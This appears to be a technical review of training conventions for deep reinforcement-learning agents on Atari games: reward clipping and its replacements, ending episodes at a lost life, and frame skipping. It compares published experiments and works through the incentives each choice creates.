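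Agents that learned directly from raw rewards also did very poorly when each game had its own network. The 2019 study by Hessel and colleagues tested this on 57 games, with eight runs per game, using A2C, a method that trains a policy and a value estimate together. The raw-reward agent did poorly even though it had two protections against extreme scales. Its optimiser, RMSProp, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, and the size of the overall gradient was capped.

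Schaul and colleagues got a different result with R2D2, a later relative of DQN with a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. Their version learned from raw rewards and roughly matched R2D2's published scores. Adding return-based scaling made no meaningful difference. They think the main reason is Adam, an optimiser related to RMSProp. In their measurements, losses above about 1 all led to updates of roughly the same size. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, scores stayed near random play at every learning rate they tried. An agent can therefore learn from raw rewards, but it needs something to control the scale of its updates, as Adam did here.

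Raw rewards can cause difficulties besides scale. In Skiing, the agent receives a large penalty on every step, so the true values are all far below zero, while a new network's estimates start near zero. Schaul and colleagues found that the average estimate could take 500 million frames to become accurate. Starting the network's output at the average return removed the delay, and the agent passed the human reference in under 2 billion frames.

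### Clipping against its replacements

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared clipped Double DQN with the Pop-Art version after 200 million frames of training. For each game they averaged the best-performing agent's score over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. Pop-Art did at least as well in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalised score was 0.4 percentage points in Pop-Art's favour, but the mean difference was 34 because a few games changed a lot. Gopher and Centipede improved greatly, and Frostbite went from a human-normalised score below 50% to near human level. Video Pinball and Star Gunner became much worse.

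In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned from the unclipped points but scored less over a whole game than the clipped agent. It learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level, while the clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor. At 0.99, both agents optimise only for rewards within a dozen or so seconds, so the Pop-Art agent maximised the points it could get soon, which also differ from the game score.

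In the 2018 multi-task experiment, agents using Pop-Art scored slightly higher with clipping than without it, at 110.7% against 107.0% with no-op starts and 101.5% against 93.7% with human starts.

The 2019 A2C study found a larger advantage for clipping. Its main agent replaced four Atari conventions with learned settings, including how long to repeat each action, and used Pop-Art for the rewards. Hessel and colleagues then swapped Pop-Art for clipping, changing nothing else, and reported that clipping "retained a significant edge" in median human-normalised score. Clipping was the only convention they tested that clearly beat its learned replacement. They show only learning curves, with no final figure, so the size of the edge is hard to state. Pop-Art still did much better in several games, such as Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in a poor policy.

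Schaul and colleagues trained their R2D2 agent on 57 games for a billion frames to compare clipping with Pop-Art, return-based scaling and the square-root squash without its linear term. Clipping had a significantly higher mean human-normalised score than the three replacements. This is limited evidence because they did only one training run per game, and a mean over Atari games depends heavily on a few games in which agents score many times the human reference.

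Pohlen and colleagues trained their agent, Ape-X DQfD, on squashed values, using 128 copies of the game and recordings of an expert human player. With a slightly larger network, it beat an average human in 40 of 42 games, with a median score of 702% of the human reference. In a test on a few games, replacing the squashed values with Pop-Art let the agent learn some of the games but made it significantly worse overall. Using unsquashed values kept training stable but also lowered the scores.

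They suggest that Pop-Art struggled because human recordings supplied a quarter of every training batch, so the network trained on highly rewarding states from the start, before the running statistics had adapted. Pop-Art updates its statistics before each gradient step to prevent this, but a small step size still allows normalised targets of up to 100, so the explanation is plausible. They did not test it, and the runs lasted only 40 hours.

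These tests don't show how squashing compares with clipping, because none of the variants restored clipping. The full agent beat clipped agents, but it also learned from the recordings, used a discount factor of 0.999 and played episodes that continued after a lost life. The same differences complicate its result in Bowling, where clipping might discourage strikes. Ape-X DQfD averaged 216.3 there with the standard network, against 17.6 for Ape-X and 30.0 for Rainbow. An older agent that also learned from recordings reached 97.0, so the recordings may explain part of the gap.

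Pop-Art can become unstable in long training runs on Asterix. The game's six-digit score counter returns to zero at 1,000,000, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Clipping would turn this into a reward of −1. In the experiments of Schaul and colleagues, Pop-Art's statistics jumped after these events and the agent's scores collapsed repeatedly. Return-based scaling stayed stable because it averages over all the data since the start of training.

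### Two explanations for clipping's strength

Clipping may do well because it keeps updates at a workable size, or because scoring often is a good guide to scoring highly in many Atari games. Clipping should still help an agent whose updates are already well scaled if the number of scoring steps is itself a useful goal, but not if update size is all that matters.

The 2018 multi-task study is the most direct test because it varied reward clipping and Pop-Art normalisation separately. Adding Pop-Art raised the median from 0.3% to 107.0% with raw rewards and from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards, so clipping alone had left much of the scale problem unsolved. With Pop-Art, switching from raw to clipped rewards added only 3.7 points, which suggests that scale explains most of the difference in the median between raw and clipped rewards in this experiment. The median could still hide large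 gains and losses in individual games that cancel out, as they did for Double DQN.

Results from training on one game at a time suggest that clipping does more than even out reward scales between games. The R2D2 agent of Schaul and colleagues already coped with raw rewards, and return-based scaling brought its losses into a narrow band across all 57 games without raising its scores. Clipping still gave a higher mean score.

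Unlike dividing by a constant, clipping also reduces differences in reward size within a game, so one rare and very large reward no longer dominates the updates. Part of clipping's advantage could come from this steadier learning rather than from the goal of scoring often. The squashed values offer a partial check, because they also shrink large rewards relative to small ones. They had a lower mean score than clipping in the same comparison, so steadier learning is less likely to explain the whole advantage.

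Schaul and colleagues also plotted each training episode's score against its number of non-zero rewards for a selection of games. An agent with clipped rewards should learn to collect more rewards, and an agent with raw rewards should learn to score more points. In several games the agents did differ in this way. In Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, however, the agent with clipped rewards could also reach the higher score. With Double DQN, the agent with raw rewards scored more in Ms. Pac-Man. Whether the number of rewards is a good guide to the score therefore depends on the agent as well as the game. A weak agent may gain a lot from learning how many points a ghost is worth, while an agent that survives longer might eat enough ghosts without learning this.

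Schaul and colleagues also built an agent that could choose between pursuing clipped and raw rewards. It had ten value estimates, one for each combination of five discount factors (from 0 to 1) and the two kinds of reward. Before each episode, a selection rule picked the estimate most likely to lead to a high game score. Without rescaling, this agent did no better than the version with a single estimate. With return-based scaling, it did much better than every single-estimate version trained on raw rewards. Schaul and colleagues attribute a good part of this gain to the agent being able to pursue clipped rewards whenever that raises the score. This evidence suggests that the agent needed well-scaled errors to learn ten estimates in one network, and that it also benefited from having the clipped goal among them.

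Hessel and colleagues came to a similar view in 2019. They judged that Pop-Art deals with scale effectively, so the remaining advantage of clipping must come from something else. They mention the value of counting rewards and possible effects on exploration and risk-taking, but did not test these separately.

Centipede is a reason not to treat the count as a general rule, because Pop-Art beat clipping there by a wide margin with both Double DQN and A2C, two quite different algorithms. Schaul and colleagues name Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve. In Skiing, clipping would turn the large penalties on each step into −1, so most of the training signal would depend on how many steps the run takes.

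### Clipping and its replacements in 2026

Papers from 2026 still use clipped rewards. *ANO* (2026), which proposes a new policy update method, trains on the sign of each reward (−1, 0 or 1) and records raw scores only for evaluation. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) does the same and sets the size of its bonus reward from the clipped values.

A description of the settings can also be misleading. According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), the code does not clip rewards while the agent plays, but it stores only the sign of each reward in the replay buffer, the memory of past steps from which the network learns. The training objective is therefore the same as with clipping at the game interface. Three papers are too few to show how common clipping is or to rule out current agents that learn from raw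 Atari points.

Newer algorithms also use the squashing function. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examines Disco103, a learning rule found by computer search that achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari. Disco103's value output uses the function of Pohlen and colleagues with a smaller linear term ($\varepsilon = 0.001$), then represents the squashed value as a distribution over 601 points between −300 and 300. A squashed value of 300 corresponds to a return of about 58,700, so the output can represent discounted returns up to that size without clipping.

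Luo tested how well such rules work at different reward scales by multiplying all rewards by a constant. The tests used small, fast environments, such as Catch, a game of catching a falling object, and simplified versions of Atari games. Random play scored 0 and the best possible play scored 1. When rewards were 1,000 times their normal size, A2C scored 0.996 with Pop-Art and 0.002 without it. When rewards were very small, both versions scored near 0.

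In Catch, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 for every reward multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. Disco103 carries an internal memory from one update to the next, and when Luo reset that memory after each update, the range shrank to 1 to 1,000. The squash was still in place, so it could not by itself make up for very small rewards. Such rescaling doesn't change the best policy, so these tests measure only how well a rule copes with scale, not whether an agent would do better by counting rewards or by adding up their points.

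## Treating a lost life as the end of the episode

The 2015 DQN treated a lost life as the end of the episode, but only during training. This removes rewards earned after the life is lost from the return the agent learns to maximise, whereas reward clipping changes how much each reward counts.

### The target after a lost life

With the end-of-episode signal written in, DQN's learning target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

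Here $d$ is 1 if the episode ends on this step and 0 otherwise. Under the game's own rules, $d$ is 1 only once per game. With life-loss termination, $d$ is 1 every time the life counter drops, so the target on that step is the reward alone, $y = r$.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. Suppose the ball has just passed the paddle, the step earns no points, and the network estimates that the rest of the game is worth 5. The target is $0 + 0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$ if the episode continues, and 0 if the lost life ends it. After many updates of the second kind, the network estimates only the discounted reward up to the next lost life. The two targets are the same when the last life is lost, because no play follows.

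*Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), which presents a fast successor to Rainbow for desktop computers, describes the setting as a negative signal for losing a life. Because the setting uses a target of 0, this is true only if the agent would otherwise expect to gain points. If it expects to lose points, a target of 0 is an improvement.

### Resetting, continuing and zeroing the discount

Programmers can apply this target in three ways, which differ in what happens to the game after a lost life and therefore in the states the agent trains on.

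The simplest way to end an episode when a life is lost is to restart the game. Every episode then begins at the opening with a full set of lives, so the agent trains only on what it can reach in one life, and a weak agent may never see the later levels of a long game. It also never practises resuming play after a death, which it must do in test games because they run until the last life is lost.

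Alternatively, the code can signal the end of an episode when a life is lost but let the same game continue. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a paper on Google's software framework for reinforcement learning research, describes the 2015 DQN method as adding artificial episode boundaries to the replay memory. EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game in parallel, has an `episodic_life` option that, according to its *Atari* page, ends the episode when a life is lost but resets the game only at a true game over. *Beyond The Rainbow* points out that continuing lets the agent experience later parts of the game.

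Each new episode then starts wherever the previous life left the game. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, a detailed reproduction of DQN, object that the starting states depend on how well the agent plays. If it broke many bricks in Breakout before losing a life, the next episode begins with few bricks left. For DQN, this affects the training data more than the targets, since the target for a given state doesn't depend on where the episode began. However, the agent's objective doesn't reward it for leaving the next life in a good position.

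Episode length can also affect how an agent explores. Bootstrapped DQN trains a group of value estimates, one of which controls play for a whole episode. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) notes that shorter episodes make it less likely that one member controls play for a long stretch while the others do nothing. Because ending episodes at a lost life could affect its results, the study also tested Bootstrapped DQN and Double DQN with that setting switched on.

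EnvPool also has an option that changes only the discount. With `zero_discount_on_life_loss`, the library reports a discount factor of 0 on the step that loses the life, and the target becomes

$$y = r + 0 \times \max_{a'} Q(s',a') = r$$

This option doesn't end the episode when a life is lost, so the code that handles episode starts doesn't run. It works only through dm_env, an interface that returns a discount with every step. The more common Gym interface has no discount field, so a researcher who switches the option on there would still be training on the full game.

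| Setting | What the game does after a lost life | Target on that step | Where episodes begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No life-loss termination | Continues | $r + \gamma \max Q$ | At the opening |
| Reset | Restarts | $r$ | At the opening, always with all lives |
| Continue and signal an end | Continues | $r$ | At the opening, or where play resumes after a death |
| Zero discount only | Continues | $r$ | At the opening |

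### When the preferred action flips

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe move and a risky one. The safe move is worth 10. The risky move earns 3 points and costs a life half the time. Playing on afterwards is worth 10 if the agent keeps the life and 8 if it loses it. The risky move is worth

$$3 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 8 = 12 \quad \text{in the full game,}$$

$$3 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 8 \quad \text{with life-loss termination.}$$

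The agent should take the risk in the full game and play safe under life-loss termination. In both cases, the risky move is better when its gain $g$ exceeds the probability of death $p$ times the price of a life:

$$g > p \times (W - L) \quad \text{(full game)}, \qquad g > p \times W_1 \quad \text{(life-loss termination)}$$

$W$ is the value of playing on with the life kept, $L$ is the value after losing it, and $W_1$ is the part of $W$ that the agent expects to earn before its next death. In the example, losing a life reduces the agent's expected score by 2 points in the full game and by 10 under life-loss termination. In the full game, the agent should take 3 points even if doing so is certain to lose the life, since $3 + L = 3 + 8 = 11$ is more than $W = 10$. With life-loss termination, it should accept at most a 30% risk of death for the same 3 points.

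The example assumes that $W_1$ is also 10, so the agent expects to earn all 10 points from playing on before its next death. If only 4 of those points come from the current life, then under life-loss termination the safe move is worth 4 and the risky move is worth $3 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5$, so the agent takes the risk.

Life-loss termination can penalise losing a life by exactly the right amount. If there is no discounting and every life starts under the same conditions, the game score is the sum of what the agent earns on each life, so $W = W_1 + L$ and the two penalties are equal. Maximising the reward on each life separately then also maximises the total. The excess caution in the example arises because discounting shrinks the value of later lives, or because the agent keeps progress from one life to the next.

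With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns an average of 0.1 reward per decision step has a value of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. If the current life will last another 500 steps, 9.93 of that comes from the current life. If 22 steps without reward follow a death, or about a second and a half of play, the value just after the death is $10 \times 0.99^{22} = 8.0$.

However, taking the risk in this game lowers the agent's score. If every reward is one point, losing the life gives up 500 steps of play and about 50 points. The risky move loses 25 points on average and gains 3. Life-loss termination makes the agent too cautious to maximise the discounted sum over the whole game, but that caution gives a higher score, which is what papers report. The risk would raise the score if a clock ended the game regardless of lives, because a death would then lose only the 22 idle steps, or 2.2 points.

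### When dying becomes attractive

Pohlen and colleagues write that ending the episode on a lost life naturally makes an agent risk-averse, because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. This holds only when the alternative is worth more than 0, so the setting doesn't discourage death if the agent expects negative future rewards.

Suppose a game takes points away as time passes. Playing on is worth −10 if the agent keeps its life and −12 if it loses it, because dying also loses points. In the full game, the agent should therefore stay alive. Ending the episode when a life is lost changes the −12 to 0, so dying becomes the best move, and the agent would give up as many as 10 points to die at once. With clipping and a penalty on every step, playing on forever is worth −100, so the incentive to die is even larger.

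When an episode runs until game over, an agent facing penalties has an incentive to lose its last life, because that stops the penalties. Ending the episode at every lost life gives the agent the same incentive on its earlier lives.

Few Atari games are likely to cause this problem. Roderick and colleagues note that almost all of them give positive rewards, and name Pong as an exception. The risk is greater for researchers who reuse the code on tasks that give a small negative reward at each step.

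### Arguments for and against the setting

Supporters of the setting argue that it helps agents learn sooner that losing a life is bad. Machado and colleagues, who recommend against it, accept that agents often struggle to learn the significance of a lost life if episodes end only at game over. One reason is discounting. In the game above, suppose the agent has three lives of 500 steps each and play resumes immediately after a death. At the start of the game, losing a life lowers the score by 50 points but the discounted value by only about 0.0004, so an agent maximising discounted value has almost no reason to avoid the death.

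Learning is also slower without the setting. Most of DQN's targets depend on the network's own estimates, which are poor early in training, but the target at the end of an episode is just the observed reward. In a game with five lives, life-loss termination provides five of these targets per game instead of one. Without it, the network has to learn how much a death reduces future reward from the difference between states with more and fewer lives, and the life counter may be only a few pixels of an 84 by 84 image. The EnvPool documentation similarly states that the option "helps the value estimation".

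Roderick and colleagues consider the extra information reasonable because many human players know the first time they play that losing a life is bad. They also find it difficult to imagine a situation in which the best policy would be to lose one. The worked example is such a situation for an agent that discounts future rewards. Their view is more plausible for the undiscounted score, but it fails in games where progress carries over from one life to the next and an occasional death saves time.

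The main objection is that the life counter is game-specific information, which the ALE's designers wanted agents to do without. Machado and colleagues question the signal's usefulness and recommend ending episodes only at game over. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) takes the same position. Roderick and colleagues, despite their favourable results, warn that the setting is hard to apply to tasks that lack such a clear signal, as in robotics. Some interfaces to the ALE did not provide the number of lives at the time, so they had to modify the software to get it.

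Pohlen and colleagues had a more practical reason to leave the setting out: the expert in their recordings had kept playing after losing lives.

*Beyond The Rainbow* calls results from agents trained with and without life information "not comparable". The agents are tested on the same games, but only one received that information during training. Libraries also differ in whether they enable the setting by default.

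### What experiments found

Roderick and colleagues trained DQN with and without life-loss termination on Breakout and Seaquest. They trained for up to 50 million decision steps and tested the agents every 250,000 steps. In Breakout, the agent trained with life-loss termination improved much faster at first. The agent trained without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. In Seaquest, which has longer episodes and more moving objects, the agent trained with life-loss termination did significantly better throughout. They call the setting essential for matching DeepMind's results, but they seem to have trained each version only once per game, so some of the difference could be chance.

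In the Dopamine experiments, which averaged five runs per setting, Castro and colleagues found that ending an episode when a life is lost improved scores in some of the simpler games. They report that this choice can dramatically affect performance, although less for DQN than for newer agents. They still turned life-loss termination off by default, following Machado and colleagues.

Castro repeated the comparison in 2025, again in Dopamine with five runs per setting, and this time reported a large effect on DQN. The difference from 2018 may come from the choice of games, since the effect varies widely between them. He presents the result as evidence that the option changes the task the agent learns, but he doesn't recommend either value.

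Machado and colleagues and the Dopamine paper both cite Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, for the claim that ending the episode at a lost life can hurt performance. That paper studied how to make agents explore. Its agent, A3C+, trained on many copies of a game at once and received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. One test was Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores rooms full of traps and rarely earns rewards. After 200 million frames with sticky actions, the agent averaged 142.50 points with life-loss termination and 1,127.05 without it. Its highest scores were 500 with termination and 3,600 without.

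The result is suggestive, but it covers one agent in one game, and Bellemare and colleagues themselves call it anecdotal. Some of their figures also look wrong. Without sticky actions, they give the same average, 273.70, with and without the setting, which is probably a copying error. Their main table also lists 142.50 for the version with sticky actions, which they describe elsewhere as having no life signal. They state clearly that the setting hurt performance in this game and helped in some others, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

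Bellemare and colleagues explain the gap by noting that losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge is very different from starting a new episode. A player with lives left can build on progress already made, but ending the episode when a life is lost gives that progress no value at the moment of death. The Dopamine paper similarly says that the agent can't learn the true consequences of losing a life under this convention. An exploration bonus may make the problem worse, because the algorithm also ignores the bonuses the agent could collect on its later lives.

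*Beyond The Rainbow* compared its agent with and without life information on three games, with three runs for the version that used it. It concludes that results with life information are invalid for comparison. Together, the experiments show that the setting often matters and that its effect depends on the game, but they are too few and too varied to give an average effect across Atari games.

### Games that wait for a key press

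Some games don't resume after a lost life until the player presses a button. In Breakout, the fire button releases the ball at the start of every round and does nothing while the ball is in play. Until the agent presses fire, it scores no points and loses no lives, and this can continue until the episode ends.

Learning to press fire is harder than it looks because pressing it now is worth only slightly more than pressing it a step later. Suppose the position just after the launch is worth 5 and the discount factor is 0.99. Pressing fire now is worth $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$, and waiting one step first is worth $0.99^2 \times 5 = 4.90$. A small error in the network's estimates can reverse the order. The screen barely changes until the agent presses fire, so the network will probably keep making the same mistake.

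The agent then escapes only through the random actions that DQN takes with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Breakout has four valid actions, so a random action is fire one time in four, and the average wait is $4/\varepsilon$ decision steps:

| Probability of a random action | Where it applies | Average wait for a random press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Training of the original DQN | 40 steps, or 2.7 seconds of play |
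| 0.01 | Training in Dopamine | 400 steps, or 27 seconds |
| 0.001 | Evaluation in Dopamine | 4,000 steps, or about 4.4 minutes |

With the lowest of these values, a stuck agent could lose most of a five-minute test game waiting for a single launch.

Many training setups use a wrapper called fire-reset, which presses the fire button at the start of every episode to launch the ball. EnvPool includes it and turns it on by default. If each lost life ends the episode but the game continues, the wrapper launches every ball, and the agent never has to learn to press the button. If episodes end only at game over, or if a lost life only sets the discount to zero, the wrapper launches only the first ball and the agent has to launch the rest.

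In code with this wrapper, switching off life-loss termination therefore changes the value of a death and also gives the agent an extra action to learn. A drop in the Breakout score could come from either change. To separate them, a researcher would have to press fire automatically after each lost life in both versions.

Life-loss termination can help with the waiting screen even without the wrapper. If the network misjudges that screen's value, full-game training propagates the error to its estimates for the play before the death. Using $y = r$ as the target when a life is lost prevents this.

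Breakout runs by Roderick and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to press the key that launches the ball. Their network could choose the launch action, and the version without life-loss termination caught up with the other version after about half of the training. Occasional long waits before launching might explain why scores varied so much without life-loss termination, but the researchers did not test this.

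## Repeating each action for several frames

With the usual frame skip of 4, the emulator holds each action for 4 frames, so the agent chooses an action 15 times per second. Reward clipping and life-loss termination apply only during training, but agents normally play their test games with frame skipping too. Frame skipping therefore affects both the training objective and the highest game score an agent can reach.

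### One decision step with a skip of 4

After the emulator draws frame $t$, it repeats the chosen action for frames $t+1$ to $t+4$. The code adds up the points from these four frames and merges frames $t+3$ and $t+4$ into the newest image in the stack.

Writing $x_t$ for frame $t$, the network makes its next choice from

$$\big[\max(x_{t-9},x_{t-8}),\ \max(x_{t-5},x_{t-4}),\ \max(x_{t-1},x_{t}),\ \max(x_{t+3},x_{t+4})\big]$$

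Castro gives almost the same stack, but with the three older pairs one frame earlier, which doesn't quite fit a regular four-frame cycle.

The agent never sees frames $t+1$ and $t+2$. If an enemy appears on frame $t+1$ and stays on the screen, the agent's response starts four frames later, on frame $t+5$. The delay is only one frame if the enemy appears on frame $t+4$, so it ranges from 17 to 67 milliseconds, much shorter than a person's reaction time.

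### Flickering objects and Space Invaders

Merging keeps flickering objects visible. Suppose a laser appears only on odd-numbered frames. Without merging, an agent with a skip of 4 sees only even-numbered frames (4, 8, 12 and so on) and never sees the laser. If its first observation had fallen on an odd frame, it would see the laser in every observation.

Mnih and colleagues used a skip of 3 for Space Invaders because the lasers were invisible with a skip of 4. With a skip of 3, the agent sees frames 3, 6, 9 and 12, which alternate between odd and even, so two of the four images in the stack show the laser. With the same discount factor, the agent also looks a quarter less far ahead in game time than it would with a skip of 4.

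Merging two neighbouring frames solves the flicker problem at any skip, because one frame is always odd and the other even. It has small drawbacks. A moving object appears in two positions at once, and taking the brighter pixel only helps with bright objects on a darker background. A dark object that flickered on a bright background would vanish from the merged image.

A network with memory may not need merging. In 2019, Hessel and colleagues gave a recurrent network single full-resolution colour frames, with no merging or stacking. It outperformed a network without memory that used the standard Atari images. The two networks differed in several ways, so the result shows only that an agent can work without the standard pipeline.

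### Ruling out finer timing

An agent that could choose a separate action for each of the next four frames would have $18^4 = 104{,}976$ possible sequences. Repeating one action for all four frames leaves 18, and some of the lost sequences matter. If a paddle moves 3 pixels per frame, an agent that repeats each action for four frames can move it only in jumps of 12 pixels, and may be unable to stop it where the ball will land.

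*An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan et al., 2021) formally treats repeating each action $d$ times as a new task, in which every action lasts $d$ frames and the discount factor is $\gamma_f^d$, where $\gamma_f$ is the discount per frame. The best policy in the new task can't be better than the best frame-by-frame policy, because an agent that chooses on every frame can also repeat its actions.

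To measure the possible loss, they define the price of inertia:

$$\Delta = \max_{s,a}\big(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a^2)\big)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ for one frame and then playing perfectly, and $Q^*(s,a^2)$ is the value of taking it for two frames and then playing perfectly. The difference is the value lost to one unwanted repetition, and $\Delta$ is the largest such loss anywhere in the game.

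Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues use this quantity to bound the loss from repeating actions. A bound follows from the definition in two steps. An action that lasts $d$ frames contains $d-1$ repetitions, and each costs at most $\Delta$, discounted by its delay. The agent pays this cost again at every decision, so the total loss is at most

$$\Delta \times \frac{1+\gamma_f+\dots+\gamma_f^{d-2}}{1-\gamma_f^{d}}$$

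For $d = 4$ and a discount of 0.99 per decision, the fraction is about 300. If the worst repetition loses the agent 0.01 of a clipped reward, its total loss is at most 3, compared with a highest possible value of 100. This guarantee is useful for a game in which the situation changes gradually.

The bound is much less useful in a game where one wrong move can be fatal. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and can lose a life by jumping off the edge. If holding the joystick for one frame too long can lose a life worth 10, $\Delta$ is about 10 and the bound is about 3,000, far above any possible loss. The bound depends on the worst state and action in the whole game, even if a good player would rarely reach that state.

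### Why repetition can still help learning

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues argue that faster learning can make up for this loss. In one-step bootstrapping, information about a reward moves back one decision at a time. A reward ten seconds away is 600 decisions ahead if the agent acts on every frame, but 150 with a skip of 4 and about 38 with a skip of 16.

They also show that a learner can evaluate a fixed policy correctly while observing only every $d$-th frame, as long as the policy still acts on every frame. The learned values converge to the correct ones provided the learner discounts by $\gamma_f^d$ and every state can occur on an observed frame. The proof splits the sum of future rewards into blocks of $d$ frames, which leaves the total unchanged.

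They tested this on an artificial task with 100 states and a single number to learn. After 100,000 steps, an algorithm that relied heavily on bootstrapping had its lowest errors with $d$ above 1. But an algorithm that relied on it very little, with a suitably lower learning rate, did best overall without any tuning of $d$. Skipping thus made up for a weakness of bootstrapping, which DQN uses at every step.

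Hessel and colleagues list further reasons why repetition helps, including that it widens the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the alternatives. In the Breakout example above, where the position after launching the ball was worth 5, waiting one decision before pressing fire reduced the value by about 0.05. If the agent chose on every frame, with the same horizon in seconds, the reduction would be about 0.012, so a network's errors could more easily hide the difference.

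Another reason to repeat actions is that it helps the agent explore. Suppose an agent moves left or right at random for one second, or 60 frames. If it chooses on every frame, its typical distance from the start is $\sqrt{60}$, or about 8 frames' worth of movement. If each choice lasts 4 frames, the distance is $4\sqrt{15}$, or about 15. The agent that repeats actions reaches a wider range of positions because its random moves cancel out less often.

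### The discount applies to decisions

DQN multiplies future rewards by $\gamma$ once per decision, however many frames the decision covers. The discount per frame, and the horizon over which rewards count for much, are therefore

$$\gamma_f = \gamma^{1/d}, \qquad \text{horizon} \approx \frac{d}{1-\gamma}\ \text{frames}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a skip of 4, the discount is about 0.9975 per frame and the horizon is 400 frames, or 6.7 seconds. The same $\gamma$ gives very different horizons at other skips:

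| Skip | Decisions per second | Discount per frame | Horizon | Weight of a reward 10 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.99 | 1.7 seconds | 0.002 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.9975 | 6.7 seconds | 0.22 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 0.9994 | 27 seconds | 0.69 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.9998 | 100 seconds | 0.90 |

Changing the frame skip without adjusting $\gamma$ also changes how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. Keeping the horizon that $\gamma = 0.99$ gives with a skip of 4 requires $\gamma = 0.99^{d/4}$ for a skip of $d$. That is 0.9975 for an agent that acts on every frame and 0.961 for one with a skip of 16.

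Hessel and colleagues also point out that changing the horizon changes the size of the returns, which affects the learning rate. Suppose a game gives one point every 16 frames. With a skip of 4, the agent gets a reward on every fourth decision, and the discounted value is about 25. With a skip of 16, it gets a reward on every decision and the value is 100, so the network has to learn values about four times as large for the same game.

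The DQN code adds up the points scored during a decision without discounting them, whereas Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues discount each frame. For the same discount per frame, discounting within the decision lowers the weight of the last frame's points by only 0.75% at a skip of 4, but by about 4% at a skip of 16.

### The best skip differs by game

In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) compared four frame skips on six of the seven games from the first DQN paper. They count only skipped frames, so 0 means the agent chooses an action on every frame, and DQN's usual setting is 3. They used neuroevolution instead of DQN, improving a population of small networks by selection and variation. The networks received the positions of objects instead of raw pixels.

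The method had five runs of 200 generations for each combination of game and frame skip. The table gives the best frame skip for each game, the average score with that skip, and DQN's 2013 score.

| Game | Best skip of 0, 20, 60 and 180 | Score in Braylan and colleagues | DQN score in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0 | 15.4 | 20 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34.2 | 168 |
| Q\*bert | 20 | 3,380 | 1,952 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 | 581 |
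| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 | 4,092 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 | 1,705 |

In Seaquest, the best agents chose an action once every three seconds, but every agent that used the same skip in Breakout scored 0. Braylan and colleagues explain that Pong and Breakout need fine movements to get the paddle to the ball. They suggest that long skips help in other games by widening exploration and linking actions to more distant events.

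The scores in the last two columns aren't comparable. Each evolutionary run's score is the highest any agent reached in a single game, while DQN's is an average over many games that included random actions. The emulator was also deterministic, so evolution could find a good sequence of moves for one particular game. Long skips make such a sequence much easier to find, because a minute of Seaquest takes 3,600 choices without skipping and about 20 with a skip of 180.

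Neuroevolution selects networks by their total score and uses no discount factor, so the gains from long skips in this experiment must come from how the agents act, explore and search, not from a longer horizon. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues mention skips of up to 180 frames as a benefit for reinforcement learning on Atari, but this evidence comes from a method that doesn't bootstrap, and only one of the six games did best at 180.

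*Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) tested longer skips on networks that read the console's memory, which doesn't flicker. In Breakout, a skip of 8 gave slightly lower scores than a skip of 4, and the study did not try a skip of 30 because of the earlier results. In Seaquest, one network scored 2,064 with a skip of 8 and 2,093 with a skip of 30, while a larger one scored 2,284 with a skip of 8 and 2,044 with a skip of 30. Unexpectedly, the scores varied much less between tests at the higher skips. A plausible reason is that an agent that makes fewer choices has fewer ways to vary its play.

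Castro's 2025 experiments are closer to current practice. He trained DQN on Atari-5, a set of five games chosen to predict results on the full collection, using several frame skips and stack sizes with five runs per setting. Frame skip and stack size both had a large effect on the learning curves. He concludes that the agent does not see the full state of the game, and that skipping, merging and stacking frames are all ways of dealing with missing information.

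The effect of stack size supports that conclusion, since a larger stack only adds information. The effect of the skip is weaker evidence, because changing the skip also changes which policies are possible. It changes the horizon too, unless the researcher adjusts $\gamma$, which Castro doesn't mention doing.

A toy task from the 2019 study by Hessel and colleagues shows that the number of repeats can matter even when an agent observes the full state. The agent starts in the first of 11 states arranged in a ring. One action moves it forward one state and the other leaves it in place. It earns 100 points for choosing to stay in the last state. The number of repeats strongly affected how well the agent learned. This is probably because an agent that repeats each action 5 times can reach the last state in two decisions, while one that repeats each action 4 times overshoots and needs eight decisions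 and almost three laps.

### Letting the agent choose the length

If the best skip differs by game, and perhaps by moment, the agent could choose it. In *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016), a DQN agent learns which skip to use instead of having a fixed one. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe two later agents. One chose between 4 and 20 repeats, and the other, FiGAR, chose from a wider range and improved considerably on many Atari games.

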